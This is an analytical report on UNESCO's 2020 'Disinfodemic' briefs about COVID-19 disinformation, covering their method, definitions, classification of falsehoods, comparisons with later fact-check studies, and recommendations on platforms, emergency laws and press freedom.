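# The 2020 UNESCO "Disinfodemic" policy briefs by Julie Posetti and Kalina Bontcheva

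## What are the two briefs, and how were they made?

The "Disinfodemic" briefs are two short policy papers on false and misleading claims about COVID-19, published in April 2020 by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Julie Posetti, a journalism researcher, and Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist, wrote both with support from the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), an American organisation that assists reporters around the world. Posetti and Bontcheva call these claims collectively the "disinfodemic". The first brief is the 16-page *Disinfodemic: Deciphering COVID-19 Disinformation*, and the second is *Disinfodemic: Dissecting Responses to COVID-19 Disinformation*.

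In the first brief, Posetti and Bontcheva sort pandemic falsehoods into nine themes and four formats, and list ten kinds of response. In the second, they examine what the people behind each group of responses assume, and what difficulties and opportunities those people have, paying attention to freedom of expression throughout. The second brief ends with options for eight audiences, including UNESCO, national governments, judges, internet companies and researchers.

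Posetti and Bontcheva announced the briefs on 23 April 2020 in two articles on the ICFJ's website, and UNESCO issued its press release the next day. The first article, *UN-ICFJ Research Examines COVID-19 Disinformation* (2020), explains that they took on the commission as part of the UN's response to the pandemic. They wanted to help governments, journalists, technology companies and the UN itself deal with falsehoods without undercutting freedom of expression. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Disinfodemic*, UNESCO argued that disinformation leads people to endanger themselves by ignoring scientific advice, breeds distrust of governments, and keeps journalists busy with rebuttals instead of new reporting. The last concern is unusual in a health emergency and reflects the authors' field and their sponsor's. The companion article, *UN-ICFJ Research Highlights Journalism's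 Critical Role in Fighting COVID-19 Disinformation* (2020), calls the survival of journalism a "mission-critical challenge" for the UN and governments.

This report's description of the briefs' contents is based on those two articles and on summaries by others, the fullest of which is from the Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication. The articles match the briefs closely but not exactly. In the second, Posetti and Bontcheva mention 40 recommendations and print a shortlist, using an asterisk to mark their own advice that is not in UNESCO's published text. In one of the marked items, they ask governments to recognise journalists as key workers.

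### The team

Posetti was the ICFJ's global research director and was affiliated with the University of Oxford and the University of Sheffield's Centre for Freedom of the Media. Bontcheva, also a member of the centre, was a professor of computer science at Sheffield and led its natural language processing research group. They worked with five collaborators: Denis Teyssou of the news agency Agence France-Presse, Clara Hanot of the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, Trisha Meyer of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Sam Gregory of the human rights video group WITNESS, and Diana Maynard of Sheffield.

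These seven people were already working on a larger project. In 2019 the Broadband Commission, which UNESCO runs jointly with the International Telecommunication Union, had ordered a global study of responses to disinformation. The research ran from September 2019 to July 2020, and the study appeared that autumn as *Balancing Act* (2020), by Bontcheva, Posetti and colleagues. According to The Communication Initiative, the second brief's scheme of responses comes from this study. That helps explain how the team could publish two briefs so early in the pandemic. It also means that they did not derive their whole framework from the pandemic material.

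### The sample

Posetti and Bontcheva explain in a note at the foot of both briefs that they worked from a sample of over 200 articles, policy briefs and research reports. They searched databases from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida; from First Draft News, which collected fact-checks; and from Index on Censorship and the International Press Institute, which monitor press freedom. They also searched academic publications and the websites of news media, governments, intergovernmental bodies, health professionals, campaign groups and think tanks. They call the search systematic, but nobody could repeat the exercise from the note, because it doesn't give the search terms, languages, cut-off date or inclusion rules, or explain how the team got from 200 documents to nine themes.

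For a survey of kinds, the design is reasonable. Fact-checkers collect examples of falsehoods and press-freedom groups collect examples of what governments do about them, and a single clear case is enough to show that a kind exists. Examples were not scarce, either. Zankova (2020), in *Access to reliable and accurate information in COVID-19 pandemic*, repeats UNESCO's figure of more than 1,500 online falsehoods that the IFCN's initiative had debunked between January and March 2020, with work in over 70 countries. (A debunk is a published fact-check that shows a claim to be false or misleading.)

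The sample cannot establish how common each kind of disinformation was, because it consists of documents about disinformation, not items of disinformation. A theme may fill many articles because journalists find it worth writing about. Counting fact-checks would not solve this. infoDOCKET's *New Analysis* (2020) reproduces findings from a Reuters Institute factsheet of the same month, for which researchers studied 225 falsehoods from First Draft's collection. They found that the number of English-language fact-checks rose by more than 900% from January to March, but cautioned that fact-checkers have limited resources and cannot check everything. The increase therefore mixes growth in falsehoods with growth in checking.

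The choice of database matters too. *Digital Infrastructures of COVID-19 Misinformation* compared the Poynter collection, one of those behind the briefs, with Google's equivalent from February to September 2020. It found only a small overlap between Poynter's 8,719 fact-checks and Google's 1,217. Claims that originated on Facebook were the subject of 43% of the fact-checks in Poynter's collection, compared with 16% in Google's. South American fact-checkers accounted for 20% of the claims in Poynter's collection and none in Google's. Some of this gap is probably due to the researchers searching Google's collection in English, and most of the study period falls after the briefs came out. Still, a team using only Poynter's collection would have formed a rather different idea of where falsehoods circulated than one using only Google's. Many IFCN members were also Facebook's fact-checking partners,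 which may explain Facebook's large share of Poynter's data.

The sample is even weaker as evidence about harm. In the introduction to the first brief, Posetti and Bontcheva call COVID-19 disinformation "more toxic and more deadly than disinformation about other subjects", but a dataset that covers only the pandemic cannot support that comparison. Zielinski (2021), in *Infodemics and infodemiology*, cites a study that attributed about 5,800 hospital admissions to false information on social media, and a BBC report of at least 800 deaths in the first three months of 2020, many of them among people who drank methanol or alcohol-based cleaning products as a cure. These figures support the word "deadly" but do not show that COVID-19 disinformation was deadlier than other kinds. Khan (2021), in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council by its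 independent expert on free expression, connects disinformation against minorities with violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it is far from obvious which kind was deadlier.

### "Infodemic" and "disinfodemic"

The World Health Organization had already called the problem a "massive 'infodemic'" in a situation report of 2 February 2020, meaning so much information, some right and some wrong, that people struggle to tell which sources they can trust. Merriam-Webster's *Words We're Watching* (2020) traces the word to a 2003 *Washington Post* column by David Rothkopf. Zielinski credits the researcher Gunther Eysenbach instead, but Merriam-Webster's account is safer because it cites a dated example.

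An infodemic is a problem of quantity and speed. Zielinski argues that even a large amount of mostly true information would need managing, because someone has to sort it, judge it and adapt it for different audiences. "Disinfodemic" covers only the false and misleading part. The task is then to answer or stop particular claims rather than guide people through too much material, and whoever applies the word has to know which claims are false. That can be hard early in a pandemic. Zielinski gives the example of hydroxychloroquine. The original research on the drug appeared in what looked like an academic journal, critics then accused the journal of being predatory, and later studies showed the research to be invalid.

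Namibia Fact Check's *Welcome to the 'disinfodemic'*, however, treated the two words as labels for "the same tide".

It is not entirely clear who first used the word "disinfodemic". Posetti and Bontcheva write in the introduction to the first brief that "this policy brief coins the term disinfodemic", and both Zankova and Zielinski credit UNESCO. But UN News had used the word on 13 April 2020, ten days before the briefs came out, in *During this coronavirus pandemic, 'fake news' is putting lives at risk*, an interview with Guy Berger, UNESCO's director for policies and strategies on communication and information. The reporter attributes the word to "some commentators" without naming them. In their own article of 23 April, Posetti and Bontcheva call it the term they "have adopted". In an undated UN News recording, Lennon's *Spreading the word, stopping the virus*, another UNESCO official,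 Moez Chakchouk, answers a question about the "so-called 'disinfodemic'".

No use of the word before 13 April has surfaced. Both UN News pieces are interviews with UNESCO officials, so most likely the word was already in use at the agency while Posetti and Bontcheva were still writing, and a reporter picked it up there. This is a guess, and an earlier source outside UNESCO may still turn up.

Meedan's *Digital health fact checking in an era of misinfodemics* credits the organisation's own researchers with coining a similar word, "misinfodemics", in 2018, for online health misinformation that contributes to the spread of real disease. Natalie Gyenes and An Xiao Mina wrote about the idea in *The Atlantic* that August. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Misinfodemics Spread Disease* (2018), their cases included Ebola in West Africa and tooth decay in parts of Australia where conspiracy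 theories about water fluoridation had taken hold.

### Effect instead of intent

In common usage, misinformation is false content that people share without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is spread on purpose. UNESCO had already taught roughly this distinction in its 2018 handbook for journalism teachers, *Journalism, 'Fake News' & Disinformation*, which Posetti co-edited and for which Berger wrote the foreword. In the passage that RealKM's *New UNESCO handbook addresses 'fake news' and disinformation in journalism* reproduces, "disinformation" means only deliberate, often orchestrated, attempts to confuse or manipulate people.

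Two years later, Posetti and Bontcheva dropped intent from the definition of disinformation. The briefs use the term for false or misleading content with harmful effects, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. They write that individuals, organised groups, some news media and official channels all share it "wittingly or unwittingly".

Berger argued for this in the UN News interview. He said some people spread falsehoods for political ends, for self-promotion, or to attract attention as part of a business, while others pass on dubious material with good intentions. Either way, he said, "the effect of sharing falsehoods is to disinform and disempower the public".

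There is also a practical argument for the wide definition, which Berger did not make. A fact-checker can establish that gargling salt water does not prevent infection, but will seldom find out who first claimed that it does, or why. Khan does not accept the wide definition, but she grants much of this. She thinks it is impossible to draw a clear line between having and lacking intent to harm, and points out that innocent people who share a malicious falsehood lend it credibility.

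But Berger also said that different motives "require different responses", and a definition that leaves out motive doesn't help in choosing among them. Zielinski considers the distinction worth keeping for this reason. Plenty of good information and better scientific literacy will help people who are honestly mistaken. Deliberate deceivers use the same channels as good information and imitate its appearance, so he expects remedies against them to come from society at large. He lists proposals such as fines, liability for platforms and the break-up of large technology companies. A fine may be suitable for someone who sells a fake cure, but it makes little sense for a worried parent who forwards the advertisement.

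Leaving intent out of the definition matters most in criminal law. If a government wrote the briefs' definition into a statute, it could prosecute people, including reporters, for honest mistakes. Khan warns that unclear terms lead to measures that endanger free expression, and in her own report she restores intent, defining disinformation as "false information that is disseminated intentionally to cause serious social harm". Posetti and Bontcheva clearly did not want such prosecutions, and they warn in the second brief about restrictive laws that hurt journalism, but a legislator could adopt their definition and ignore the warning.

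The word "effect" also implies more than the authors could show, because they did not measure any effects. *Balancing Act* uses nearly the same definition but refers to "potentially harmful consequences", which requires someone to predict the harm. One example in the authors' first article is the false story that dolphins had returned to the canals of Venice, and it is hard to say whom that story hurt.

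The team did not use the wide definition consistently. UNESCO's stated aims for the briefs include countering falsehoods from "misinformation and disinformation", a phrase that would be redundant if disinformation included misinformation. In *Balancing Act*, Bontcheva and colleagues offer 23 questions for testing a proposed response. The ninth is whether the response recognises "the difference in motivation" between deliberate falsehood, which they label disinformation there, and unwitting falsehood, which they label misinformation. The effect-based definition works well enough for describing what circulates, but the team needed to consider intent again when judging what anyone should do about it.

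## How do the briefs classify pandemic falsehoods, and does the classification hold up?

Posetti and Bontcheva sort falsehoods in two ways, by theme and by format. A theme is what a falsehood is about, and a format is the form in which people present or spread it. In their first article on the briefs, Posetti and Bontcheva give these examples of the nine themes:

| Theme | Examples |
|---|---|
| Origins and spread | 5G networks or chemical weapons manufacturers are to blame for the virus; the label "Chinese virus" |
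| Medical science | Drinking or gargling cow urine, hot water or salt water keeps the infection out of the lungs |
| Statistics | Distorted figures for cases and deaths |
| Society and environment | Stories that set off panic buying; false information about lockdowns; dolphins in the canals of Venice |
| Economic impacts | Social isolation is not economically justified; the pandemic is creating jobs overall |
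| Politicisation | COVID-19 is equivalent to flu; baseless claims about how long the pandemic will last or whether tests are available |
| Discrediting of journalists and news outlets | Unsupported accusations that an outlet spreads disinformation |
| Fraud for financial gain | Scams that steal private data |
| Celebrities | False stories that an actor has the disease |

Their examples of the four formats are less specific. "Emotive narrative constructs and memes" mix strong language, opinion and lies with some truth, and are especially hard to uncover on closed messaging apps. Another format is images and videos that have been altered, invented or taken out of context. "Disinformation infiltrators and orchestrated campaigns" include adverts for false cures, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over private data), and bots and trolls that stir up nationalism or sow discord in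 online communities. "Fabricated websites and authoritative identities" include fake government and company sites, and pages that imitate news and report bogus cases.

### Why one falsehood fits several themes

Suppose a scammer copies a national health agency's website to sell a pill that supposedly cures COVID-19. The claim about the pill belongs under medical science, and the sale belongs under fraud. If the page carries a forged endorsement from a film star, it also belongs under celebrities, and if it accuses newspapers of hiding the cure, it also belongs under the discrediting of journalists. The scam can fit several formats too. The copied site is a fabricated website, a doctored photograph of the film star would be an altered image, and a network of bots promoting the link would make it an orchestrated campaign.

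This happens because the themes are based on different criteria. Medical science, economic impacts and the origins of the virus are subjects. Journalists and celebrities are the people a falsehood attacks or features. Fraud is a motive, and so is much of politicisation, which includes content "designed to mislead for political advantage". The formats have the same problem, since the briefs list phishing and adverts for false cures under orchestrated campaigns, although these are also typical frauds.

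Classifying falsehoods by motive is odd, because Posetti and Bontcheva left intent out of their definition of disinformation. To classify an item as fraud, a reader has to decide what its creator wanted. The politicisation category is also difficult to apply, because it includes "one-sided and positively framed information" that plays down facts inconvenient to people in power. Such information may mislead without containing any false statements.

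This does little harm if a journalist or official uses the list as a reminder of what to look for. It would be a serious flaw in a counting scheme, because two careful people could file the fake agency's pill under different themes and both be right. Posetti and Bontcheva didn't count anything, so the best test of their list is to compare it with the work of people who did.

### Two counts of fact-checked claims

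The first count comes from the Reuters Institute's April 2020 factsheet, *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, which covers 225 falsehoods. The researchers took First Draft's 2,871 fact-checks for January to March, removed those that weren't in English, and drew the 225 at random from the remaining 1,253. Two coders recorded each falsehood's type, source, claims and apparent motive as separate variables, and they could record several claims for one item. They could have classified the fake agency's pill by recording the cure under claims and the sale under motive.

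The researchers also measured agreement between the two coders with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 for claims and 0.82 for type, but only 0.68 for motive. They call the motive score marginal and attribute it to the difficulty of judging motive from content. Anyone who applied the briefs' fraud and politicisation themes would face the same difficulty.

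The most common claims, in 39% of the sample, concerned what public authorities were doing about the pandemic, from local governments to the World Health Organization (WHO). Posetti and Bontcheva have no theme for these, so a user of their list would have to put a false report of a lockdown under society and a false statement about a ministry's supply of tests under politicisation. This is the most serious gap in the list, because the evidence for it already existed in March 2020. It also has practical consequences. The Reuters Institute researchers doubt that many people would believe a government that rebuts a falsehood about itself, and they recommend that independent fact-checkers and news media do the rebutting. Posetti and Bontcheva could have used that argument in their case for journalism.

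Profit was rarely the motive. Six items (3%) were obviously linked to cures, vaccines or protective equipment for sale, and another eight (4%) were clickbait on pages full of advertising. This is weak evidence against a fraud theme, because the researchers suspect that fact-checkers overlook much low-grade commercial material, and phishing emails are unlikely to reach fact-checkers at all.

The Reuters Institute study partly supports the briefs' classification of formats. In its sample, 59% of the items twisted or reworked existing and often true information, while 38% were entirely invented. This fits the briefs' remark that emotive narratives contain "elements of truth". But the briefs put altered, invented and decontextualised images into a single format, and the study's figures show why it would have been better to separate them. Real images and videos with a false description made up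 24% of the sample. The sample contained few doctored images or videos, all made with simple editing tools, and no deepfakes. A fact-checker can often expose a mislabelled photograph by finding the original. One such picture, of untouched vegan food on an otherwise empty shop shelf, dated from a hurricane in 2017.

Neither of the briefs' lists classifies falsehoods by who spreads them. Even the celebrity theme covers stories about famous people rather than stories they spread. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent figures produced or spread 20% of the items in the Reuters Institute's sample, but those items attracted 69% of the likes, comments and shares. The exact figure is uncertain, because the researchers could find engagement data for only 145 of the 225 items and a few very popular posts can dominate the total. Their report that reworked content drew significantly more engagement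 than invented content is less reliable, because the test statistic they print (t = 1.241, with 137 degrees of freedom) is well below the usual threshold of about 1.98.

Song, Petrak and colleagues (2021) did a much larger count in *Classification aware neural topic model for COVID-19 disinformation categorisation*. Bontcheva co-wrote the paper, as did Diana Maynard, who had also worked on the briefs. The team trained a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, and ran it on all 7,609 debunks that members of the International Fact-Checking Network published between January and June 2020.

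The ten categories come from the Reuters Institute study, and Song and colleagues cite the first brief only for the word "disinfodemic". Timing is a simpler explanation for this than Bontcheva losing faith in the nine themes. Volunteers labelled the training data at a hackathon that, according to the paper, ended on 13 April 2020, ten days before the briefs came out. The Reuters Institute's categories also had the advantage that its researchers had already tested them on real claims and measured agreement.

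Even so, the claims were hard to label. The 27 volunteers labelled 2,192 false claims, but when more than one of them labelled the same claim, they agreed only 51% of the time. Song and colleagues discarded the work of the two least reliable volunteers and any label given with low confidence, which left 1,293 claims and raised agreement to 73%. The classifier uses BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each text into numbers, compresses those into a small set of topics, and chooses a category from the topics. It matched the volunteers' labels 63.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for BERT without the topics and 19.4% for always guessing the largest category.

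Song and colleagues point out that the classifier's 63% is better than the volunteers' original 51%. This comparison is too favorable to the classifier, because they tested it on the cleaned data, where the volunteers agreed 73% of the time.

The table gives the classifier's counts, along with a rough match to the briefs' themes.

| Category | Debunks | Share | Closest theme in the briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
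| Public authorities | 1,672 | 22% | None; partly politicisation or society |
| Community spread and impact | 1,527 | 20% | Origins and spread; statistics |
| Prominent actors | 1,160 | 15% | Celebrities; discrediting of journalists |
| Medical advice | 1,115 | 15% | Medical science |
| Conspiracies | 809 | 11% | Origins and spread |
| Vaccines, treatments and tests | 396 | 5% | Medical science |
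| Virus transmission | 330 | 4% | Origins and spread; medical science |
| Public reaction | 301 | 4% | Society and environment |
| Virus origins and properties | 151 | 2% | Origins and spread |
| Other | 148 | 2% | None |

Because more than a third of the labels are probably wrong, small differences between categories mean little, and the public authorities category may not really have been larger than community spread. The broad picture agrees with the Reuters Institute's, but this is not independent confirmation, because the two studies share categories and draw on much of the same fact-checking. In an appendix, Song and colleagues assign claims that the virus came from animals to the category for its origin, but put claims that someone created it as a bioweapon under conspiracies. The briefs' origins theme includes both kinds, so a count by theme would have been much higher than the 151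 Song and colleagues give for the virus's origin.

The briefs lack a theme for public authorities, while Song and colleagues have no category for fraud or for economic impacts. Their analysis also shows how the main subject changed over time, which a fixed list cannot do. Conspiracy theories were the main subject at the very start of 2020, followed by claims about community spread and the virus's origin from late January, and then medical advice until early March. Public authorities became the main subject after WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March.

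### Vaccines and restrictions

Posetti and Bontcheva finished their list before there was a COVID-19 vaccine, though they write that anti-vaccination campaigns had already "honed" many of the disinformation formats. A false claim about a vaccine would fit under medical science, which covers immunity and prevention, but that theme proved far too narrow for the vaccine falsehoods that followed.

Kotseva, Vianini and colleagues (2023), in *Trend analysis of COVID-19 mis/disinformation narratives*, examined 58,625 articles published from 2020 to 2022 on 460 websites that fact-checkers and other experts had identified as frequent sources of falsehoods. The team, which included staff of the European Commission's research centre, sorted the articles into 12 broad "supernarratives". More than 21,000 articles, almost 36%, were about vaccines, and the number rose sharply in November 2020 as the first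 results on vaccine effectiveness appeared. All other false health claims, such as the claim that nicotine prevents infection, accounted for 5.5% of the articles.

Many of the vaccine articles had little to do with medicine. Some objected to compulsory vaccination or vaccine passports as violations of rights, and others described a plot by Bill Gates and a global elite. A health ministry can answer a claim about side effects with safety data, but the data won't help much with an objection to vaccine passports. The briefs list false information about lockdowns as just one example in their society category, but in September and October 2020, criticism of restrictions and claims of creeping dictatorship made up 47% of the articles.

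By contrast, attacks on news media and fact-checkers accounted for less than 1%. This suggests that Posetti and Bontcheva included the journalism theme because of the damage such attacks can do, or because of their own field, and not because of how common the attacks were. It doesn't show that the theme was a mistake, since the theme also covers the abuse of reporters, which would hardly show up in a collection of website articles. Kotseva and colleagues also warn that most of the sites in their sample were American, Western European or Russian, that they left out social media, and that their method for grouping similar articles excluded about 90% of what they had collected.

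*Misinformation Through the Lens of Dutch News Media and Public Health Authorities* (Blanco-Herrero, van den Putte and van der Meer, 2026) is consistent with this. It analysed 698 news articles about pandemic misinformation and 1,333 tweets from Dutch health bodies, from January 2020 to May 2023. Vaccines were the most common topic in both, accounting for 31.8% of the articles and 61.3% of the tweets. Claims about the virus's origin and danger were more common early on, and vaccine claims peaked in the second half of 2021.

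These figures measure what journalists and officials chose to address, not what was circulating. The share for tweets is probably inflated, because the researchers counted any tweet that could ease a doubt, including one in which an immunologist advised against waiting for a vaccine tailored to the omicron variant. Health bodies would naturally post many such tweets during a vaccination campaign. The choice of source also affects the figures for other topics. Misinformation about the virus's origin appeared in 20.2% of the news articles but in only one tweet.

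Blanco-Herrero and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the confusion in the briefs' themes. They separate topics, which are neutral subject areas such as vaccines, from narratives, which are recurring storylines such as the idea that someone designed the vaccines to do harm. A story about Bill Gates can then be one narrative that touches several topics, so coders don't have to choose a single category for it. However, the coders found no narrative in 47% of the articles and 72% of the tweets.

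### The origin of the virus

For claims about the origin of the virus, the difficulty is whether they are false. Posetti and Bontcheva write that scientists first identified cases connected to an animal market in Wuhan, and contrast this with "many conspiracy theories that accuse other actors and causes". They name two of the accused, 5G networks and chemical weapons manufacturers. They also object to the label "Chinese virus", but as prejudiced, not as a false account of the virus's origin. They do not mention a laboratory leak, and neither does The Communication Initiative in its summary of the brief.

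A laboratory leak is among the main explanations that scientists and governments now consider for the virus's origin, while 5G and the chemical weapons industry are not. In June 2025, WHO (2025) released the conclusions of its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, a panel of 27 independent experts. The panel found that "the weight of available evidence" suggests the virus passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration, including a laboratory leak. China had not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety conditions in the city's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes Tedros as saying that neither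 WHO nor the panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the virus's origin.

"Laboratory leak" covers more than one claim. According to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent...* (2025), the panel found no scientific evidence that the virus escaped from a laboratory after being deliberately manipulated there. But a leak could also have happened without manipulation, if researchers collected a natural virus and accidentally caught it.

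American agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* reports that the FBI and the Department of Energy lean towards a laboratory incident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies consider a natural origin more likely. The CIA shifted towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence and no new evidence. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a leak as the "true origins" of the disease. In June 2026 Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released documents on the subject. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report of 27 May 2020 among them. According to IBTimes UK, that report gave equal weight to a laboratory and a natural origin. Analysts inside the American government were therefore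 taking a laboratory origin seriously about a month after the briefs came out.

An animal origin is still the most likely explanation, so Posetti and Bontcheva's starting point has held up reasonably well, as has their judgement of the theories they named. But their phrase "other actors and causes", read literally, makes every alternative to the market a conspiracy theory, including an accident, which nobody has ruled out. Their own definition requires disinformation to be false or misleading, and no one has shown that the accident hypothesis is either. Specific claims about an accident can still be false, such as the claim that the documents of June 2026 prove a leak.

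Kotseva and colleagues had to make this decision explicitly. Their annotators discussed at length whether to move the story that the virus escaped from a Wuhan laboratory from conspiracy theories to geopolitics, and left it where it was because there was no evidence for an artificial origin. That is a good reason to reject claims that the virus was engineered, but it doesn't show whether a natural virus escaped by accident. The choice mattered because the Wuhan story made up nearly 75% of their conspiracy articles. They had similar trouble with predictions of the death toll. They classed articles from February 2020 that forecast "up to 4.4 million deaths" as fearmongering, and the toll later passed 6.7 million.

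Fact-checkers can partly remedy this by rating a claim as lacking evidence instead of false. They did so in 94 of the 7,609 debunks that Song and colleagues studied, and about half of those 94 concerned medical advice. The briefs' themes and formats include no such label for unresolved claims.

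## What did the briefs say about platforms, governments and free expression?

In the second brief, Posetti and Bontcheva discuss measures such as platforms deleting claims and prosecutors charging people for making them. Misjudging a disputed claim, such as one about the origin of the virus, does little damage in a list of themes, but it does more if it leads to deletion or prosecution.

The briefs start from a four-stage model, summarized in The Compass for SBC's *Combating the Disinfodemic* (2020), an entry in an online library for health communicators. People produce disinformation, transmit it, receive it, and reproduce it by passing it on. Each response acts on one or more of these stages. For example, if a scammer copies a health agency's website to sell a fake cure, an advertising ban discourages production by cutting the scammer's income. A search engine that ranks the site low limits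 transmission. At the reception stage, a reader who knows how to check a web address is harder to fool, and an appeal to think before sharing may stop others from reproducing the disinformation by forwarding the link.

The ten responses fall into four groups. According to The Communication Initiative, Posetti and Bontcheva grouped them by aim rather than by who carries them out, so a ministry and a newspaper that both check facts belong in the same group.

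| Group | Responses | Assumption | Main challenge | Main opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying disinformation | Monitoring and fact-checking; investigation | Checking brings out the truth and holds people accountable for false claims | There are too many falsehoods, in too many languages, to check them all | Journalists can improve their craft and credibility |
| Governing production and distribution | Laws and policy; national and international campaigns | Central changes to the communications environment can reduce disinformation or its impact | Restrictions can harm journalism | Governments can support independent news media |
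| Acting within production and distribution | Curation; technology and algorithms; economic measures | Companies have the freedom, ethics and competence to organise content | Companies make inconsistent and opaque decisions | Companies can become more transparent, and publishers can earn trust |
| Supporting audiences | Ethical appeals; education; empowerment and credibility labels | People are moral, rational and open to learning | Every measure has to respect human rights | Education and reminders can strengthen people's skills and norms |

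Writing down the assumptions was useful because some of them look doubtful. The fourth group assumes that audiences are rational, but Posetti and Bontcheva write that disinformation works by "focusing on beliefs rather than reason". In the second brief, they acknowledge that many responses were in use without evidence that they worked.

The second group is too broad. It includes both prison sentences for false statements and campaigns that publish corrections, which have little in common except that they are centrally directed. The briefs' human rights test is a better guide to how dangerous a government measure is than the measure's place in the scheme.

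### Platforms

Posetti and Bontcheva doubted that internet companies were acting as the third group assumed. A company that makes inconsistent decisions can treat two similar posts differently, and if it doesn't explain those decisions, neither the person whose post it removes nor an outside researcher can tell which rule it applied.

Automation aggravated both problems in the spring of 2020, when the companies were short of human reviewers. Software that recognises a false claim may also remove a debunk, since the debunk must repeat the claim to answer it. The fact-checker can appeal, but this helps only if someone is available to read the appeal. Posetti and Bontcheva recommended that companies avoid "overreliance on automation", expand human review, and openly monitor how the staff shortages affected users' chances of redress.

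The briefs also recommended that platform companies give more money to fact-checkers and independent news organisations, but openly and with "no strings attached", so that the grants would not look like public relations. The concern is reasonable, because a platform that pays fact-checkers is paying people to examine its own service.

Some of their other requests are harder to reconcile with this distrust. They asked companies to make "credible news content" more visible and to compensate its publishers. This requires companies to decide which news is credible, the kind of judgement that Posetti and Bontcheva said companies were making inconsistently and out of public view. More transparency would reduce the problem but not remove it.

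### States

Governments can do more harm than platforms, because they can imprison people. Posetti and Bontcheva hold governments to a standard from human rights law, under which any limit on expression has to be "legal, necessary and proportionate to the purpose".

*Fighting the 'Infodemic'* (Radu, 2020) describes two laws that show how the test works. Bolivia's interim government issued a decree in March 2020 that threatened people who "misinform or cause uncertainty to the population" with one to ten years in prison. Legality requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, but almost any news about an epidemic can cause uncertainty. Ten years is also disproportionate for a mistaken remark. South Africa made it an offence to publish a statement intended to deceive people about the virus, someone's infection or the government's measures, with a maximum of six months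 in prison. That law is much clearer and milder. Its necessity is harder to judge, because that depends on whether something less drastic, such as a published correction, would have worked. Radu reports fears that even the South African offence would deter journalists from holding leaders to account.

The second brief mainly argues that restrictions on false information can defeat their own purpose. When a government outlaws false information to protect public health, officials may use the law's vague wording against critical reporting. Even the expectation that they will can lead reporters to drop stories and sources to stop talking. Fewer people are then left to expose falsehoods, including the government's own. The Centre for Freedom of the Media writes in its summary that such laws may criminalise critical journalism intentionally or unintentionally.

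The case for relying on a free press to counter disinformation depends on journalists correcting more falsehoods than they spread. Posetti and Bontcheva themselves write that "some news media and official channels" share disinformation. The point about official channels supports their case, since a government that spreads falsehoods is badly placed to punish others for it, but the point about news media is harder to reconcile with it. Guy Berger of UNESCO partly answered this in an interview with UN News, noting that news media work "openly in the public sphere", while much disinformation travels through private messages. Anyone can rebut a newspaper's false story, but a television channel that misleads in the open may reach far more people than a chat group.

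The briefs usually respond by asking governments and companies to help only "independent", "quality" or "credible" journalism, but someone must then decide which outlets qualify. This objection doesn't weaken their case against criminal penalties, because opposing those penalties protects everyone's speech and requires no list of good outlets. Their case for subsidies and special visibility is weaker, because a government could give the money to friendly outlets by calling them credible.

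### The 40 recommendations

The table gives examples of the 40 recommendations. It covers six of the eight audiences, leaving out UNESCO and other international institutions. The examples come from the authors' article and The Communication Initiative's summary.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Governments | Check responses against human rights standards; release more official data, including on pandemic spending; fund independent journalism and media and information literacy |
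| Police and judges | Teach officers the protections that journalists have, to prevent arbitrary arrests; apply international standards in disinformation cases |
| Internet companies | Explain removals; improve redress; consult outside groups; apply the pandemic's lessons to political disinformation |
| News media | Invest in fact-checking and investigations; report on the human rights effects of pandemic measures; prepare staff for abuse and attacks |
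| Civil society groups | Run media and information literacy programmes for children and older people |
| Researchers | Work with journalists; monitor responses; make women's expertise visible |

The shortlist in the ICFJ article focuses on journalism. It has 22 items, although the authors say it has 21. Six are for governments, six for news media, six for internet companies, two for researchers, and two for police and judges together. Three of the items are the authors' additions to UNESCO's text.

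The first addition is key-worker status for journalists. UNESCO is unlikely to have objected to the principle, since Berger had said ten days earlier that there was a strong case for treating the media as "an essential service". In practice, though, a government that grants this status has to decide who counts as a journalist, and may refuse its critics. The second is a request for governments and internet companies to set up secure data exchanges that protect privacy, so that journalists and researchers can study what circulates on social media. The third, which is close to Bontcheva's own work, is a request for researchers to build better tools for detecting disinformation and for writing and promoting debunks.

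### Emergency laws after April 2020

Many governments passed the kind of laws the authors had warned against. Jamie Wiseman of the International Press Institute counted at least 17 countries that passed a law or decree against false information in roughly the first eight months of the pandemic. Wiseman's *Rush to pass 'fake news' laws during Covid-19* quotes the second brief's warning of a "grave risk" to journalism and supports it with examples. Russian authorities could fine news outlets up to €117,000, and within weeks the media regulator was using new rules to block and fine outlets that reported critically on the pandemic. The United Arab Emirates announced heavy fines for sharing medical information that contradicted official statements, which left no legal way to correct an official mistake.

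Radu had counted 18 governments by July 2020, six of them in Europe. The two counts are probably not independent, because Radu also cites the institute's tracker. Researchers at the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) in Washington found that 78 countries passed 105 laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022, 36 of them in 2020 alone. Governments passed fewer than three such laws a year from 2011 to 2015, and an average of about nine a year from 2016 to 2022, excluding 2020. Some of the 105 laws promote media literacy or make platforms more transparent, so the total overstates the number of threats to free expression.

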